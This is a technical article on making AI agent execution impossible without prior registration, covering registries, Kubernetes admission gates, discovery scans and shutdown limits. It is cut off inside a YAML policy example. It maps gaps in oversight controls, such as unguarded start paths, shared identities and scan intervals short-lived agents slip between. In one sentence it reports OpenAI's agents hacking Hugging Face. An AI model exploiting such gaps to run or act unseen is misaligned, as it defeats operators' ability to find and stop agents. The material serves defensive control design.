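# Register Before Run: Making AI Agent Execution Impossible Without Registration

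## What must be registered and what a registration gate can promise

Registration before execution controls AI agents by requiring an organisation to keep one authoritative list of them. The machines, cloud platforms and network services that could run an agent do so only if it is already on the list. An agent here is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as reading a mailbox, changing code, querying a database or placing an order, and carries them out through tools. Agents can start other agents, called subagents, which may finish within seconds, so a list that people fill in by hand soon falls behind.

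Operators usually want such a list so that they can shut agents down, since they can stop only the agents they know are running. Some platforms leave much of this tracking to the customer. In Bedrock AgentCore, a service from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs customers' agents, each user's interaction with an agent gets its own session. According to AWS's *Stop a running session*, the caller must supply a session's ID to end it, and AWS recommends that applications keep track of their active sessions themselves. A customer who has lost the ID can't rely on the operation in AWS's *ListSessions* to find the running program, because it lists sessions in AgentCore Memory, a separate resource. By contrast, the operation in Anthropic's *List Sessions* returns the sessions of that company's managed agents, each with a snapshot of the agent's definition from when the session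 began.

Large developers have the problem too. In July 2026, OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible for an intrusion at Hugging Face, another AI company, until a week after the intrusion peaked, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Terms, and a company to try them on

An execution is one running instance of an agent, from start to stop. An agent can have many executions at once, or none. The registry is the authoritative store of records, and each record lists what runs, who owns it, what started it, when it expires and how to stop it. A registration gate is a component that does not start or serve an execution unless a valid record exists for it. A start path is any way an execution can start. The boundary is the set of machines, accounts and start paths that the organisation intends the gate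 to cover.

Agents run on the same infrastructure as other software. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs and isolated from other programs on the same machine. A Kubernetes cluster is a group of machines on which the Kubernetes software starts, monitors and restarts containers on request. A cloud account lets a customer rent machines and services from a provider, and has its own bill and permissions. A serverless function is code that the provider runs in response to an event, on machines the customer does not manage. A workload is any program that someone asks a cluster or cloud platform to run, whether or not it contains an agent.

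Suppose a company has one Kubernetes cluster, three cloud accounts, 500 laptops and one model gateway, which is a proxy that its agents' calls to models and tools are supposed to pass through. One of its agents is an orchestrator that assigns work to subagents. At peak it starts 50 subagents a second, and each runs for 40 seconds on average, so about 50 × 40 = 2,000 are running at once.

### The promise

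A registration gate can promise this company the following: within the boundary, every running execution has a record, and that record existed before the execution started. Slightly more formally, for every execution e that is running inside the boundary at time t, the registry holds at time t a record r such that

r describes e, and written(r) < started(e).

The promise runs in one direction only. Every execution has a record, but a record need not have an execution, since the program may have crashed on starting or finished a second ago. For shutdown that is the right way round to err. A stop command sent to something already gone costs an error message, while a missing record costs an agent that nobody stops. (The error message can itself mislead. AWS returns the same response for a session that has ended and for one it cannot find, so a mistyped ID looks like success.)

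The hard requirement is that registration come before execution. Microsoft runs a registry for agents called Agent 365, and its *Require Users to Register Agents in Agent 365 Registry Before Use* warns that unregistered agents may lack clear owners and bypass security controls. This is a sensible rule for staff, but it does not itself stop an unregistered agent from running. For custom agents, which run outside Microsoft's own agent platform, Microsoft's *Register and manage custom agents* lists as a prerequisite an agent that the customer has already deployed at a reachable endpoint. The agent therefore runs before it is registered, for any length of time, and it stays unregistered if the developer forgets the second step.

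The record also has to last until the execution ends. If records expire after an hour and the agent runs for two, the company has an unregistered agent running for the second hour, even though it passed the gate. To prevent this, either expiry must trigger a stop or the registry must keep the expired record until something confirms that the execution has ended.

### Three conditions

Suppose the promise fails, and some execution is running inside the boundary without an earlier record. It got there by some start path. Perhaps that path never led through a gate. Perhaps it did, and the gate let the execution through anyway, because it could not reach the registry or because its rules covered only certain kinds of workload. Or perhaps gate and registry were sound until somebody changed them: switched off the rule, or deleted the record afterwards. Executions that were already running when the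 gate went in are a special case of the uncovered path. There is no further way for the promise to fail, so it holds if three conditions do:

- Coverage: every start path inside the boundary passes a gate.
- Refusal: the gate refuses whenever it finds no valid record.
- Integrity: the party under control can alter neither the gate nor the records.

To preserve integrity, an agent may request new records but must not write them itself. The orchestrator, for example, has to request 50 a second. A separate service should write each record and take fields such as "started by" from the caller's verified identity instead of from what the caller puts in the request.

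*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, works out how a shared computer could withstand a malicious user with a legitimate login. Its answer is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of permissions. In Anderson's examples, the permissions are READ and WRITE for data and EXECUTE for programs. A registration gate is in effect a reference monitor for EXECUTE alone, with the registry as its list.

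Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper proof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing. "Always invoked" is coverage and "tamper proof" is integrity. Refusal doesn't need a separate requirement, since the mechanism by definition checks against the list. Smallness matches none of the three conditions above because it concerns how anyone could know that the other conditions hold.

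Modern gates do badly on that requirement. Anderson faulted GCOS III, an operating system of the day, partly because it and its supporting software had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse. The control software of a cloud platform is much larger, and its customers cannot read it. So the example company can test its gates but cannot establish that they are complete. Anderson had little faith in such tests, arguing that when a team of hired attackers fails to break in, the owner has learned only that the system's security is unknown.

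Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave coverage its current name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They specified that this includes initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which designers tend to forget. A container that the cluster restarts after a crash is a new execution, and so is one that a backup system starts during an outage. At 50 starts a second, the company will be tempted to save time by reusing the results of earlier checks. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of any scheme that does this, because the permission may have changed since the check.

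Refusing to run unregistered agents follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which denies access unless it has been explicitly permitted. They argue that people are more likely to notice mistakes under this rule. If a gate admits only registered agents, a bug will tend to block a legitimate one, and its owner will quickly complain. If the gate admits everything except known bad agents, a bug will let something through and nobody will complain. This is a good reason to prefer a registry of permitted executions to a blocklist. Another is that nobody can block agents by name before hearing of them.

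Saltzer and Schroeder point out that finding out whether a user could reach a file means checking the file's permissions, whether the user could change those permissions, whether the user could change who may change them, and so on upwards. This matters for integrity because the example company's registry may be perfectly locked while a developer on the orchestrator team holds administrator rights over the cluster, including the right to remove the gate.

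### Complete, truthful, stoppable

If all three conditions hold, the company has a complete list of its agents. The inventories platforms offer today are different. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and running agents, has an inventory page that shows users only the agents they have permission to see, so two administrators may see different lists, as Microsoft notes. It is also unclear which list counts, because Foundry enters a published agent in the Agent 365 registry, while Microsoft states elsewhere that such agents are absent from the registry in Entra, its identity service. Neither arrangement is unreasonable for its purpose, but neither establishes that no other agents are running.

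But a complete list may still be false. A gate can check that a record exists and that it names the container being started. It is much harder to check that an agent registered as an invoice reader reads only invoices, because agents take much of their behaviour from instructions that arrive after they start. Records can also become outdated when owners change jobs or when an agent's real state no longer matches the recorded one. *Runaway Agent Issue*, a user's report from AWS's GitHub repository carried on a mirror site, describes an agent on AgentCore that looped for about 58 minutes and cost $72.67. The report says that when the user called the stop operation, AWS answered that it could not find the session or that the session had been terminated, but the container kept calling the model. This is one customer's account, and AWS's own documentation describes the stop operation as immediate.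 Still, a registry should list an agent as stopped only after something has checked that it has stopped.

Even a complete and accurate list of agents does not by itself give an administrator the power to stop them. According to Microsoft's documentation, an administrator can "Block" a Foundry agent in the Microsoft 365 admin center, but this affects only whether the agent appears in Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The agent keeps its compute and remains fully functional in the Foundry portal and at its other integration points. A separate action, "Stop", removes the compute behind a deployment and makes the agent unavailable everywhere.

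Even "Stop" only prevents new runs and does not end existing ones. It is also unavailable for an unpublished agent that consists only of a prompt and settings, with no container of its own. Such an agent has no deployment to stop, so the administrator has to delete it. For custom agents, Foundry has its own "Block", which refuses incoming requests at the gateway while the agent keeps running on its host machine. This makes an agent that waits for requests harmless, but an agent halfway through a long task could still do harm.

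Microsoft runs customers' agent containers as "hosted agents". The first version of that service had manual start and stop, and Microsoft's migration guide gives 22 May 2026 as the end of support for it. According to Microsoft's *Manage hosted agents*, the newer version has no manual start or stop operations and instead provides compute when a request arrives and removes it after 15 idle minutes. Deleting the agent ends its active sessions. The operation in Microsoft's *Stop a session* ends a single session, but the caller must know the agent's name and the session's ID. AWS has the same requirement, which is the strongest practical argument for recording the ID at the start.

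Permissions are another obstacle. An administrator's role in Microsoft's directory does not by itself give access to the Azure subscription that contains the agent's compute. A Global Administrator can raise their own access, but an AI Administrator cannot and must get access from the subscription's owner or a Global Administrator. A company should find out before an emergency whether its administrators have the access they need.

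### Which thing gets a record

"Register every agent" is ambiguous, because at least five different things could each have a record.

The coarsest unit of registration is the agent's definition, which consists of its model, instructions and tools. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) proposes a design of this kind on AWS. Each agent enters the registry as a draft before it is evaluated, and the registry governs its promotion based on test evidence. Teams usually register an agent only after they have evaluated it and decided to release it. The proposed design controls which agents may go into production, but it does not track how many copies of each are running at a given time.

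A deployment is one version of a definition placed on compute, and in Foundry "Stop" acts on the deployment. A deployment used to be a fair stand-in for a running program, but with hosted agents whose compute is allocated and released over time, one deployment may have no live executions or many.

The session comes closer. On AgentCore, a standard session runs in its own small virtual machine for up to eight hours, under an ID that the customer's application or the runtime supplies. Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions* defines a Foundry session as an isolated sandbox for one logical workload, such as one user's chat. It can persist for up to 30 days, though its compute shuts down when idle and returns on the next request. One session ID can therefore cover dozens of separate executions. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) for November describe built-in tools that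 let an agent in the managed AgentCore harness, the ready-made program around the model, delegate to subagents. Several agents may then work inside one session, which would appear as a single entry in the platform's session list.

Once an agent uses subagents, each choice of what to register has a drawback. If the example company registers only the orchestrator, one record covers about 2,001 executions, and the only way to stop any of them is to stop them all. If it registers each subagent, the registry must handle 50 new records a second at peak, or 180,000 an hour. A later section discusses this load.

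An even finer unit is the single call to a model or tool. If each subagent makes one every four seconds, there are 500 calls a second, each over almost as soon as it begins. Being able to stop a call is therefore of little use, but refusing the next one is useful and only requires the call to carry the ID of the execution that makes it.

A reasonable rule is to register the smallest unit that the operator might want to stop separately and that some platform can stop separately. For the example company, that unit is the execution. Each subagent counts as its own execution, with a link to whatever started it. Definitions also keep their records, which serve as templates that execution records point to. A subagent that exists only as a task inside the orchestrator's process is an awkward case. It can have a record, but no platform can end it without ending the orchestrator, and its record should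 include that limitation.

### When several agents share one identity

Whatever unit is registered, a record helps only if the operator can connect it to what is happening. Operators usually make that connection through an identity, the account under which a program signs in to other systems. Saltzer and Schroeder called the holder of such an identity a principal and defined it as the unit of accountability. If several agents sign in as one principal, they can be held accountable only as a group.

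In Foundry, several agents can operate behind one registration. Developers work in projects, and Microsoft explains that all unpublished agents in a project share an identity, which saves administrators from setting permissions again for every experiment. According to Microsoft's administrator guide, each agent has its own identity and registration, but prompt agents can also run through a shared project endpoint, using the project's infrastructure and identity. Foundry creates no further registrations for these endpoints or identities, so counting Agent 365 entries does not show a company how many agents operate behind each one. Microsoft advises against using project endpoints in production and describes the shared identity as having a "broader blast radius". Publishing an agent gives it a distinct identity and its own audit trail.

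An agent's identity is not always clearly separate from its project's. *Foundry agent app ID keeps changing*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, describes an agent whose calls reached a tool sometimes under its own identity and sometimes under the project's. The reply attributed this to differences in execution path and continuing changes in the platform. A gate that admits calls by identity would have treated the agent as two callers, one of which could have been any agent in the project.

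The loss is greatest at shutdown. The customer with the looping AgentCore agent finally stopped it by denying its role all access to the model. The change took 30 to 60 seconds to propagate, and then the agent's next call failed, along with the calls of every other active session on that role. The report called this side effect unacceptable for production. Giving each runtime its own role would have limited the damage to that runtime's sessions, and giving each execution its own identity would have limited it to the agent at fault.

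### What a record has to contain

Most existing agent registries are meant to help agents and developers find an agent that can do a job. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five registries and lists name, endpoint and basic capabilities as the common attributes of the earliest kind. Foundry's inventory adds version, status, error rate and estimated cost. It lacks facts that someone trying to stop an agent at night would need, because it has no column for an owner, a parent or an expiry date, and its "Runs" column is a monthly count.

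| Field | Why shutdown depends on it |
|---|---|
| Execution ID, in the form the platform uses | Stop operations at AWS and Microsoft ask for it |
| Location: account, cluster, machine or device | The same name may exist in three accounts |
| Definition and exact version | Lets the operator stop every copy of a faulty version |
| Owner and a deputy | Someone must know what breaks if the agent stops |
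| Parent execution | Stopping a parent may leave its subagents running |
| Identity and credentials in use | The fallback is to cut off access |
| Stop method, and who has permission to use it | "Block", "Stop" and "Delete" do different things |
| Others who depend on the same resource | One stop may hit other teams or customers |
| Start time and expiry | Gives forgotten executions an end |
| Last confirmed state, with the time of the check | Separates "told to stop" from "stopped" |

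Some of these fields, most importantly the platform's ID, exist only after the execution starts. The registry can still create the record first, under its own ID. The gate attaches that ID to the execution as it starts, and the platform's ID is added to the record a moment later. This way, no execution starts without a record. The stop method is the field most likely to be wrong, since nobody uses it on an ordinary day. In Foundry, it also depends on the type of resource, because published applications have a stop button in the admin center and plain agents don't. The resource ID shows which type an entry is.

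### The example company's start paths

A claim of coverage applies to every way an agent can start, so the company has to list them all. The table gives a first list. Each gap has a partial remedy, and no gate covers more than a few rows.

| How an execution can start | Gate that could cover it | Gap, and what narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks the cluster to create a workload | Admission control: the cluster checks the request before accepting it | Programs that start on a machine without such a request; restrict direct access to machines |
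| A program starts directly on a cluster machine | A rule on the machine about which programs may run | General-purpose programs that load an agent as data; keep them off these machines |
| Someone creates a virtual machine or agent runtime in a cloud account | A policy across all three accounts on creating resources | The policy covers the resource and not each session; check again at invocation |
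| An event triggers a serverless function | A policy at deployment, with a check at each run | The function's own code may perform the check; make its credentials depend on a record |
| An employee starts an agent on a laptop | A list of permitted programs on the device | Agents inside permitted applications; control their extensions and their model access |
| The orchestrator starts a subagent as a new workload | Admission control, with a registry that can take 50 records a second | Pressure to skip the check at peak; plan capacity for it |
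| The orchestrator starts a subagent inside its own process | The gateway refuses model and tool calls without a record | The subagent exists, though without a model; give each one its own identity |
| An agent uses a model on the company's own accelerators, past the gateway | Hardware attestation: signed evidence of what the machine is running | Models small enough for ordinary processors; control which programs may run |
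| An agent runs on a personal device or an outside provider's service | None that the company operates | Outside the boundary; limit credentials and data |

The laptop row is easy to underrate. Microsoft points out that an agent on an employee's machine can read files and execute code without touching managed cloud services. Such an agent never passes through the gates in the cluster or the three accounts. The cloud rows keep changing, so a company can acquire a new start path without deploying anything. During 2026 AWS added a second way to run AgentCore agents, on rented machines in the customer's own account. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes this as an option for agents that no longer fit the eight-hour limit. In November AWS let agents on those machines run their own virtual machines inside a session. The delegation tools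 arrived the same month as part of defaults that AWS manages and may change, and AWS advises customers who need a fixed boundary to list the permitted tools one by one.

The gateway rows rely on the second half of the definition of a gate, the refusal to serve. This is a weaker promise because an unregistered agent may still be running somewhere, but it gets no answers from the company's models and cannot use tools behind the gateway. For most agents, that is nearly as good as stopping them from running, since an agent without a model is idle. But the gateway does not stop an agent that has found another model to call, so the laptop and accelerator gates are also needed.

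The orchestrator's internal subagents remain the hardest case. If only the orchestrator can see them start, only it can register them, which makes the system being controlled part of the gate. Anderson's rule was to treat programs that the monitor does not check as part of the security apparatus and hold them to the same standards of tamper resistance and testing. An orchestrator in which an AI model decides what to start next is unlikely to meet those standards. The company would do better to have a small, separate service start the subagents, creating each one as its own workload after the registry has written the record.

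## Blocking unregistered agents or finding them afterwards

A company can also list its agents without blocking any of them. It lets agents start unregistered, then finds them by scanning machines, querying cloud platforms and reading logs. This discovery-based inventory is much easier to introduce than a registration gate because it doesn't interrupt anyone's work when it goes live. However, an agent can act before anyone has a record of it.

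### Preventive and detective controls

Auditors have long sorted controls by this difference. COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2012), guidance from a committee of American accounting and finance bodies, defines a preventive control as one that aims to avoid an unintended event when it would first occur. A detective control aims to discover the event after initial processing "but before the ultimate objective has concluded". COSO gives issuing financial reports as one example of an objective, so if a clerk enters a wrong figure in March, a colleague may have months to find it before the reports come out.

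There is far less time with agents. The example company's subagents run for 40 seconds on average, then finish their work and exit. A scan that finds a subagent's traces ten minutes later may help an investigator, but on a strict reading of COSO's definition, it comes too late to count as a detective control. If an agent runs for eight hours, a scan after ten minutes would still be early in its run.

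In its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tells federal managers to consider preventive controls first because these are generally the most cost-efficient. Where managers would prefer prevention but can't implement it, GAO wants stronger and faster detection. It adds that the value of a detective control depends on how promptly somebody corrects the problem. Organizations should therefore measure the time until somebody stops an agent, not just the time until it appears on a dashboard.

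Both kinds of control appear in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency. One blocks every program not on an authorised list. Another has the organisation search automatically for unauthorised hardware and software, then isolate it, cut off its network access or notify someone. A registration gate resembles the authorised list, but it also requires a record for each execution. A discovery-based inventory resembles the automatic search. NIST also advises organisations to update inventories during installation, since they are more likely to miss information if they wait. Requiring registration before execution is the strictest form of that advice.

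NIST lets each organisation decide how often to search, but FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, requires continuous detection with a delay of at most five minutes, according to Cloudaware's copy of the requirement, *CM-8(3) Automated Unauthorized Component Detection (M)(H)*. Five minutes is quick for detecting an unauthorised server, but seven of the company's subagents could run one after another in that time.

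### What current registries do

AWS Agent Registry, a catalogue of agents and tools, became generally available in five regions on 31 August 2026, according to AWS (2026). Teams publish records, a curator approves them, and developers or other agents search the catalogue for something they can use. AWS says the approval step is meant to ensure that only records meeting the organisation's criteria are discoverable.

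Approval does not control whether an agent can run. *Agent Discovery at Runtime With AWS Agent Registry*, by Caylent, a consultancy that was a launch partner for the product, states that the registry handles discovery, not invocation, and that customers must separately enforce permission to call an agent. A team can deploy an agent while its record is still a draft, and any caller that already has the agent's address and the right permissions can use it. Controls that sit in the path of the traffic, such as Google's Agent Gateway, are a different kind of product, which a later section discusses.

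The registry can also create records automatically. With auto-detection on, AWS catalogues every AgentCore runtime (the deployed agent program) and every AgentCore gateway across an organisation's accounts. This would help the example company because one setup covers all three accounts and any that join later, with nothing to install in them. But the runtime exists before its record does, and the first sweep can take up to 20 minutes. Auto-detection covers only those two types of resource, so an agent in an ordinary container or serverless function will not appear. It also covers only one region per registry.

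The resulting records are only partly useful for shutting agents down. Each identifies the account, the region, the runtime and, if there is one, the runtime's workload identity. AWS does not fill in an owner. It copies the version number at first detection and does not update it after later releases, so an operator can't rely on that field to find every copy of a faulty version. AWS also labels every runtime an agent, because auto-detection cannot distinguish an agent from a server that only provides tools. When a team deletes a runtime, its record disappears too, which keeps the catalogue tidy but leaves investigators with less evidence.

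Most importantly, the record describes a runtime, not the sessions inside it, so a runtime with 2,000 live sessions looks the same as an idle one. The pricing suggests that AWS intended the records for deployments. If every subagent had a record, the company's orchestrator would take 100 seconds to use up the 5,000 free records that Caylent reports AWS provides each month.

Microsoft's Agent 365 also has a feature called registry sync, which copies agents into its registry from Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie once an administrator supplies credentials. In the preview that Microsoft documents, the administrator starts each sync with a button, so the list is only as current as the last sync. Scheduled syncs are due in "a future release". Microsoft (2026) planned general availability for July. The AWS permissions in the setup instructions allow the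 feature to list, read, invoke and delete Bedrock agents, but AgentCore does not appear in them, so agents there may not show up.

Microsoft says administrators will soon be able to start, stop and delete synced agents from the registry, with deletion first. These controls act on agents that already exist. The inventory may also be incomplete. Microsoft describes it as covering "all agents operating in the organization", but warns on the same page that some older agent identity blueprints, the templates behind agents' identities, may not appear until someone registers them.

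In one case registration does seem to affect whether an agent runs. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) warned customers that agents registered only through an interface due to retire from 15 June 2026 "will stop functioning" unless somebody registered them again. The notice does not explain what would stop them, and it does not cover agents that were never registered.

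### What a periodic scan misses

Suppose a discovery tool takes a snapshot of all running agents every T seconds. An agent lives for L seconds and starts at a moment unrelated to the schedule. The tool finds it if a snapshot falls within its life, so

P(found) = min(1, L/T).

With a snapshot every 600 seconds, a subagent that lives for 40 seconds has a 40/600 chance, or about 6.7%, of being recorded. Counting subagents gives the same fraction. At peak, 30,000 subagents start between snapshots, and each snapshot lists only the 2,000 running at that moment, so the other 28,000 never enter the inventory.

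Forty seconds is an average, and when lifetimes vary, snapshots catch a disproportionate number of long-running subagents. The overall share caught stays at 6.7% as long as no subagent outlives the interval. If nine in ten subagents live for 10 seconds and the tenth lives for 310, the average is still 40 seconds, but a snapshot finds 1.7% of the short ones and 52% of the long ones. The long ones then make up more than three quarters of the list, although they are only a tenth of the subagents started. Anyone relying on the snapshots would think that a typical subagent runs for minutes.

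Scanning more often helps the company find agents more than it helps stop them. A snapshot every 40 seconds finds every subagent that runs for 40 seconds, but on average each has only 20 seconds left to run. If the company needs d seconds after a snapshot to stop a subagent, the share it can stop in time is (L − d)/T, where L is the subagent's lifetime, T is the time between snapshots, and d < L ≤ T. With d at 30 seconds, the company can stop a quarter of the 40-second subagents when scanning every 40 seconds, and 1.7% when scanning every ten minutes.

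None of this matters much for long-lived agents. With a snapshot every ten minutes, an agent that runs for eight hours appears in about 48 snapshots, the first within ten minutes of its start.

### Discovery at its best

Many platforms can log every time someone creates a container, invokes a function or calls a model, however briefly the program runs, so it would be unfair to judge discovery by snapshots alone. Event logs have no sampling gap, so all 28,000 missing subagents would appear in them. Developers also don't have to change how they work.

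Log entries take time to arrive, and the section on short-lived executions gives figures for cloud logs. If the delay is five minutes, the log at any given moment lists every subagent that started more than five minutes ago, nearly all of which have finished, and almost none of the 2,000 that are running. The operator can't use the log to find most of the running subagents, but can stop the orchestrator, which started hours ago and is in the log. No new subagents start after that, and most existing ones finish within a minute or two if stopping the orchestrator doesn't end them immediately. If the company can accept what they do in that time, a log is enough to shut down even this fleet.

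Incomplete coverage is the more serious limit. NIST notes that organisations choose to log only some of the events their systems could log, and that some limit logging to save resources. Anderson's requirement that a security check always be invoked therefore applies to a logger as much as to a gate. A log entry may also show only that a container started, so someone still has to work out whether it held an agent.

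### Start paths that the designers missed

A gate acts only on requests that reach it. If its designers overlooked a start path, agents started through that path never request a record, so the gate never refuses them. The registry still looks healthy because every record in it is valid. Testing the known paths will not reveal the problem either.

COSO has a parallel from bookkeeping. A company checks each sales order's billing address against its customer file. This check helps with accuracy, but it can't show whether the company has processed all its approved orders. For that, COSO suggests numbering the orders in sequence and checking that none is missing.

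Unregistered agents have no sequence numbers, so the company needs an independent count to find them. It could use the model provider's bill, network logs or the list of programs running on each machine. An agent that appears in one of these records but not in the registry either started through a path with no gate or got past a gate that should have blocked it.

A low chance of finding any single execution matters less for this purpose, because people tend to use a start path more than once. If an unregistered 40-second agent runs n times at random moments, snapshots taken every ten minutes find it at least once with probability 1 − (14/15)^n, which is about half after ten runs and 97% after fifty. One sighting is enough to start an investigation. The formula fails if a scheduler starts the agent every ten minutes, just after each scan, because no snapshot will ever include it unless the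 scans are moved to random times.

Finding no unregistered agents doesn't prove that none exist, because the independent list may have the same gap as the registry. If the company checked an AgentCore gate using only AWS's auto-detection, for example, it would still miss an agent in a serverless function.

### Survey evidence on unknown agents

Surveys suggest that most organisations have agents they did not know about, but they record opinion and experience and do not count running programs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Survey Reveals 82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, from an industry association, reports that 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, while 68% were highly confident in their visibility. If the same people answered both questions, at least half were highly confident and had still found a previously unknown agent.

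IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 418 IT and security professionals that a vendor, Token Security, commissioned. In the survey, 41% had discovered unknown agents more than once. The agents turned up most often in internal automation or scripting environments.

The 82% reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) is the share of organisations that found at least one agent or workflow that security or IT had not known about. It does not measure what share of agents lacked a record, or how many nobody has found yet.

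Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which the agent-security vendor Zenity also publicised, found that 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. The Alliance reported that detecting and responding to agent incidents took hours and even days. Discovery at that speed would be too slow to stop any of the example company's subagents.

Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, surveyed 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents at large firms in the US and UK. It reports that firms do not actively monitor or secure 47% of their agents, but Beauceron Security's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* gives 53% for the same survey. The two figures add up to 100, so one account may have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares. Neither figure measures how many agents are unregistered, since registered agents can also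 go unmonitored.

Vendors backed or promoted all three surveys, and none of the surveys measures the share of executions that start without a record. A company can get a better figure for itself by running discovery for a few weeks before turning on a gate.

### Choosing by cost

The most obvious drawback of a gate is that it sometimes blocks legitimate work. At 180,000 starts an hour, a gate that is wrong once in 10,000 times blocks 18 legitimate subagents an hour. If the registry is down for a minute at peak and the gate fails closed, 3,000 subagents do not start.

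A gate can also lead developers to run blocked agents on personal laptops with personal accounts, where the company has neither a gate nor logs. A strict gate could therefore leave the company knowing about fewer of its agents than before. It is unclear how often this would happen, but the risk is a strong reason to make registration take seconds and to require human approval only for risky agents.

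The main drawback of discovery is that an unregistered agent can act until someone finds and stops it. Staff also have to investigate the search results.

These costs can be put into a rough formula. Let u be the share of starts that would be unregistered, and h the harm per minute that a record would have let someone prevent. L is the agent's lifetime, and D is the time discovery takes to find and stop it. Let w be the share of starts that the gate wrongly refuses, and c the cost of each such refusal. The gate is the better choice when

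u × h × min(L, D) > w × c.

The table applies this to three agents. The first loses money at the rate of the looping AgentCore agent described earlier, about $1.25 a minute. The other figures are hypothetical. The last column divides the loss from one unregistered run by the cost of one wrong refusal.

| Agent | Harm per minute | Lifetime | Time to find and stop | Loss per unregistered run | Cost of a wrong refusal | Wrong refusals worth accepting to block one such run |
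|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running agent stuck in a loop | $1.25 | 8 hours | 60 minutes | $75 | $100 | 0.75 |
| Subagent reading public web pages | $0.05 | 40 seconds | 10 minutes | $0.03 | $0.10 | 0.33 |
| Subagent able to place orders | $3,000 | 40 seconds | 10 minutes | $2,000 | $20 | 100 |

Whether to use a gate for the looping agent is a close call, and faster discovery would be an easier fix. For the web reader, a gate is worthwhile only if it blocks at least three unregistered runs for every legitimate one it refuses. For the subagent that places orders, a gate is worthwhile even if it makes many mistakes.

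A short lifetime limits the harm an agent can do, but discovery can't reduce that harm because the agent finishes before anyone can act. A short lifetime is therefore a reason to use a gate only if the agent can do something serious in that time. If a single action can't be undone, such as deleting a database, the company should measure the full loss from that action rather than the harm per minute.

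So the company should put a gate on any start path where an unregistered agent could do more harm, before it finishes or discovery stops it, than the gate's mistakes would. Discovery is enough on the other paths inside the boundary. The company should also run discovery where it has gates, to find the start paths it missed.

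## Refusing unregistered workloads in a Kubernetes cluster

The example company's orchestrator starts its subagents in the Kubernetes cluster. If some of them can place orders, finding unregistered ones after they start running is too late, and a gate that blocks them beforehand is worth having despite its mistakes. The cluster is also the easiest place to build a gate, because every ordinary request to start something there goes to a single program, the API server, which can refuse the request before anything runs.

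Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that start together on the same machine, or node. Someone sends the API server a description of the pod they want, and the API server stores it in etcd, the cluster's database. A scheduler then picks a node, and the kubelet, a program on that node, starts the containers. Because the kubelet works from what the API server has stored, a check that runs before storage also runs before execution.

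### From a request to a running pod

Suppose the company starts subagents through a small, separate service called the launcher. The launcher writes a record for a new subagent and then calls the API server to create its pod.

The API server first authenticates the request to establish that it comes from the launcher's account, then checks whether that account is authorised to create pods in this namespace (a named division of the cluster). The company can block many requests at this step by letting very few accounts create pods where agents run. But *Kubernetes Admission Controllers*, from the project behind the popular policy tool Kyverno, notes that role-based permissions are too coarse for some purposes. They can allow or forbid the launcher to create pods, but they can't require each pod to have a record.

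Admission control can refuse unregistered workloads. It has two phases. Mutating admission controllers run first and may change the pod, for instance by filling in default settings. Validating admission controllers run next and may only accept or reject it. A single rejection in either phase ends the request and returns an error to the caller. If every controller accepts, the API server converts the pod to its storage format and writes it to etcd, the last two steps in iximiuz Labs' *Tutorial on Kubernetes*. Requests that only read data skip admission, which is harmless here because they can't start a workload.

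The registration check should run in the validating phase. A check in the mutating phase might approve a pod that another controller then changes before the API server stores it.

### Webhooks, built-in policies and policy engines

Kubernetes has no built-in concept of a registered agent, so the company has to add the check itself. One way is to use a webhook, a service that the API server calls during admission. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the API server sends the webhook the pod's full description, the operation, and the verified name and groups of the account making the request. The webhook allows or rejects the request and can add a message for the caller. By default, the API server waits 10 seconds for a reply. If none comes, the failure policy setting determines whether the request goes through, as a later section discusses.

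The other way is a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, stable since Kubernetes v1.30. Its rule is written in the Common Expression Language (CEL), and the API server evaluates it without calling anything else. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* explains that a policy has no effect until an administrator also creates a binding, which specifies where the rule applies and whether a violation leads to a refusal, a warning or an audit entry. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends CEL over webhooks where possible, since there is no extra server to run. A CEL expression can read the pod, the request, the namespace and a designated parameter object inside the cluster, but it can't query a registry elsewhere.

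Gatekeeper and Kyverno are policy engines that run inside the cluster as admission webhooks. Administrators write the rules, and the engines apply them when the API server calls. Both can do things that a plain CEL policy can't, such as looking up data outside the request. They can also audit objects that already exist. *KEP-3488*, the design document for Kubernetes' built-in policies, deliberately left such auditing to outside projects. A registration gate needs an audit at least once, because admission control never examines pods that were already running when the gate was installed.

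The choice between a policy engine and a home-made webhook for the gate depends mostly on who will maintain the code. A company that already runs Gatekeeper or Kyverno for other rules should probably add registration there. A company that runs neither would be adding a large component to enforce one rule, and Anderson's preference for a mechanism small enough to analyse is a reason not to.

### The weakest gate: a required label

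A label is a name and value attached to a Kubernetes object. The simplest gate refuses any pod without a registration label:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: require-execution-id
spec:
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - resources: ["pods"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
  validations:
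  - message: "Register this execution before starting it"
    expression: >-
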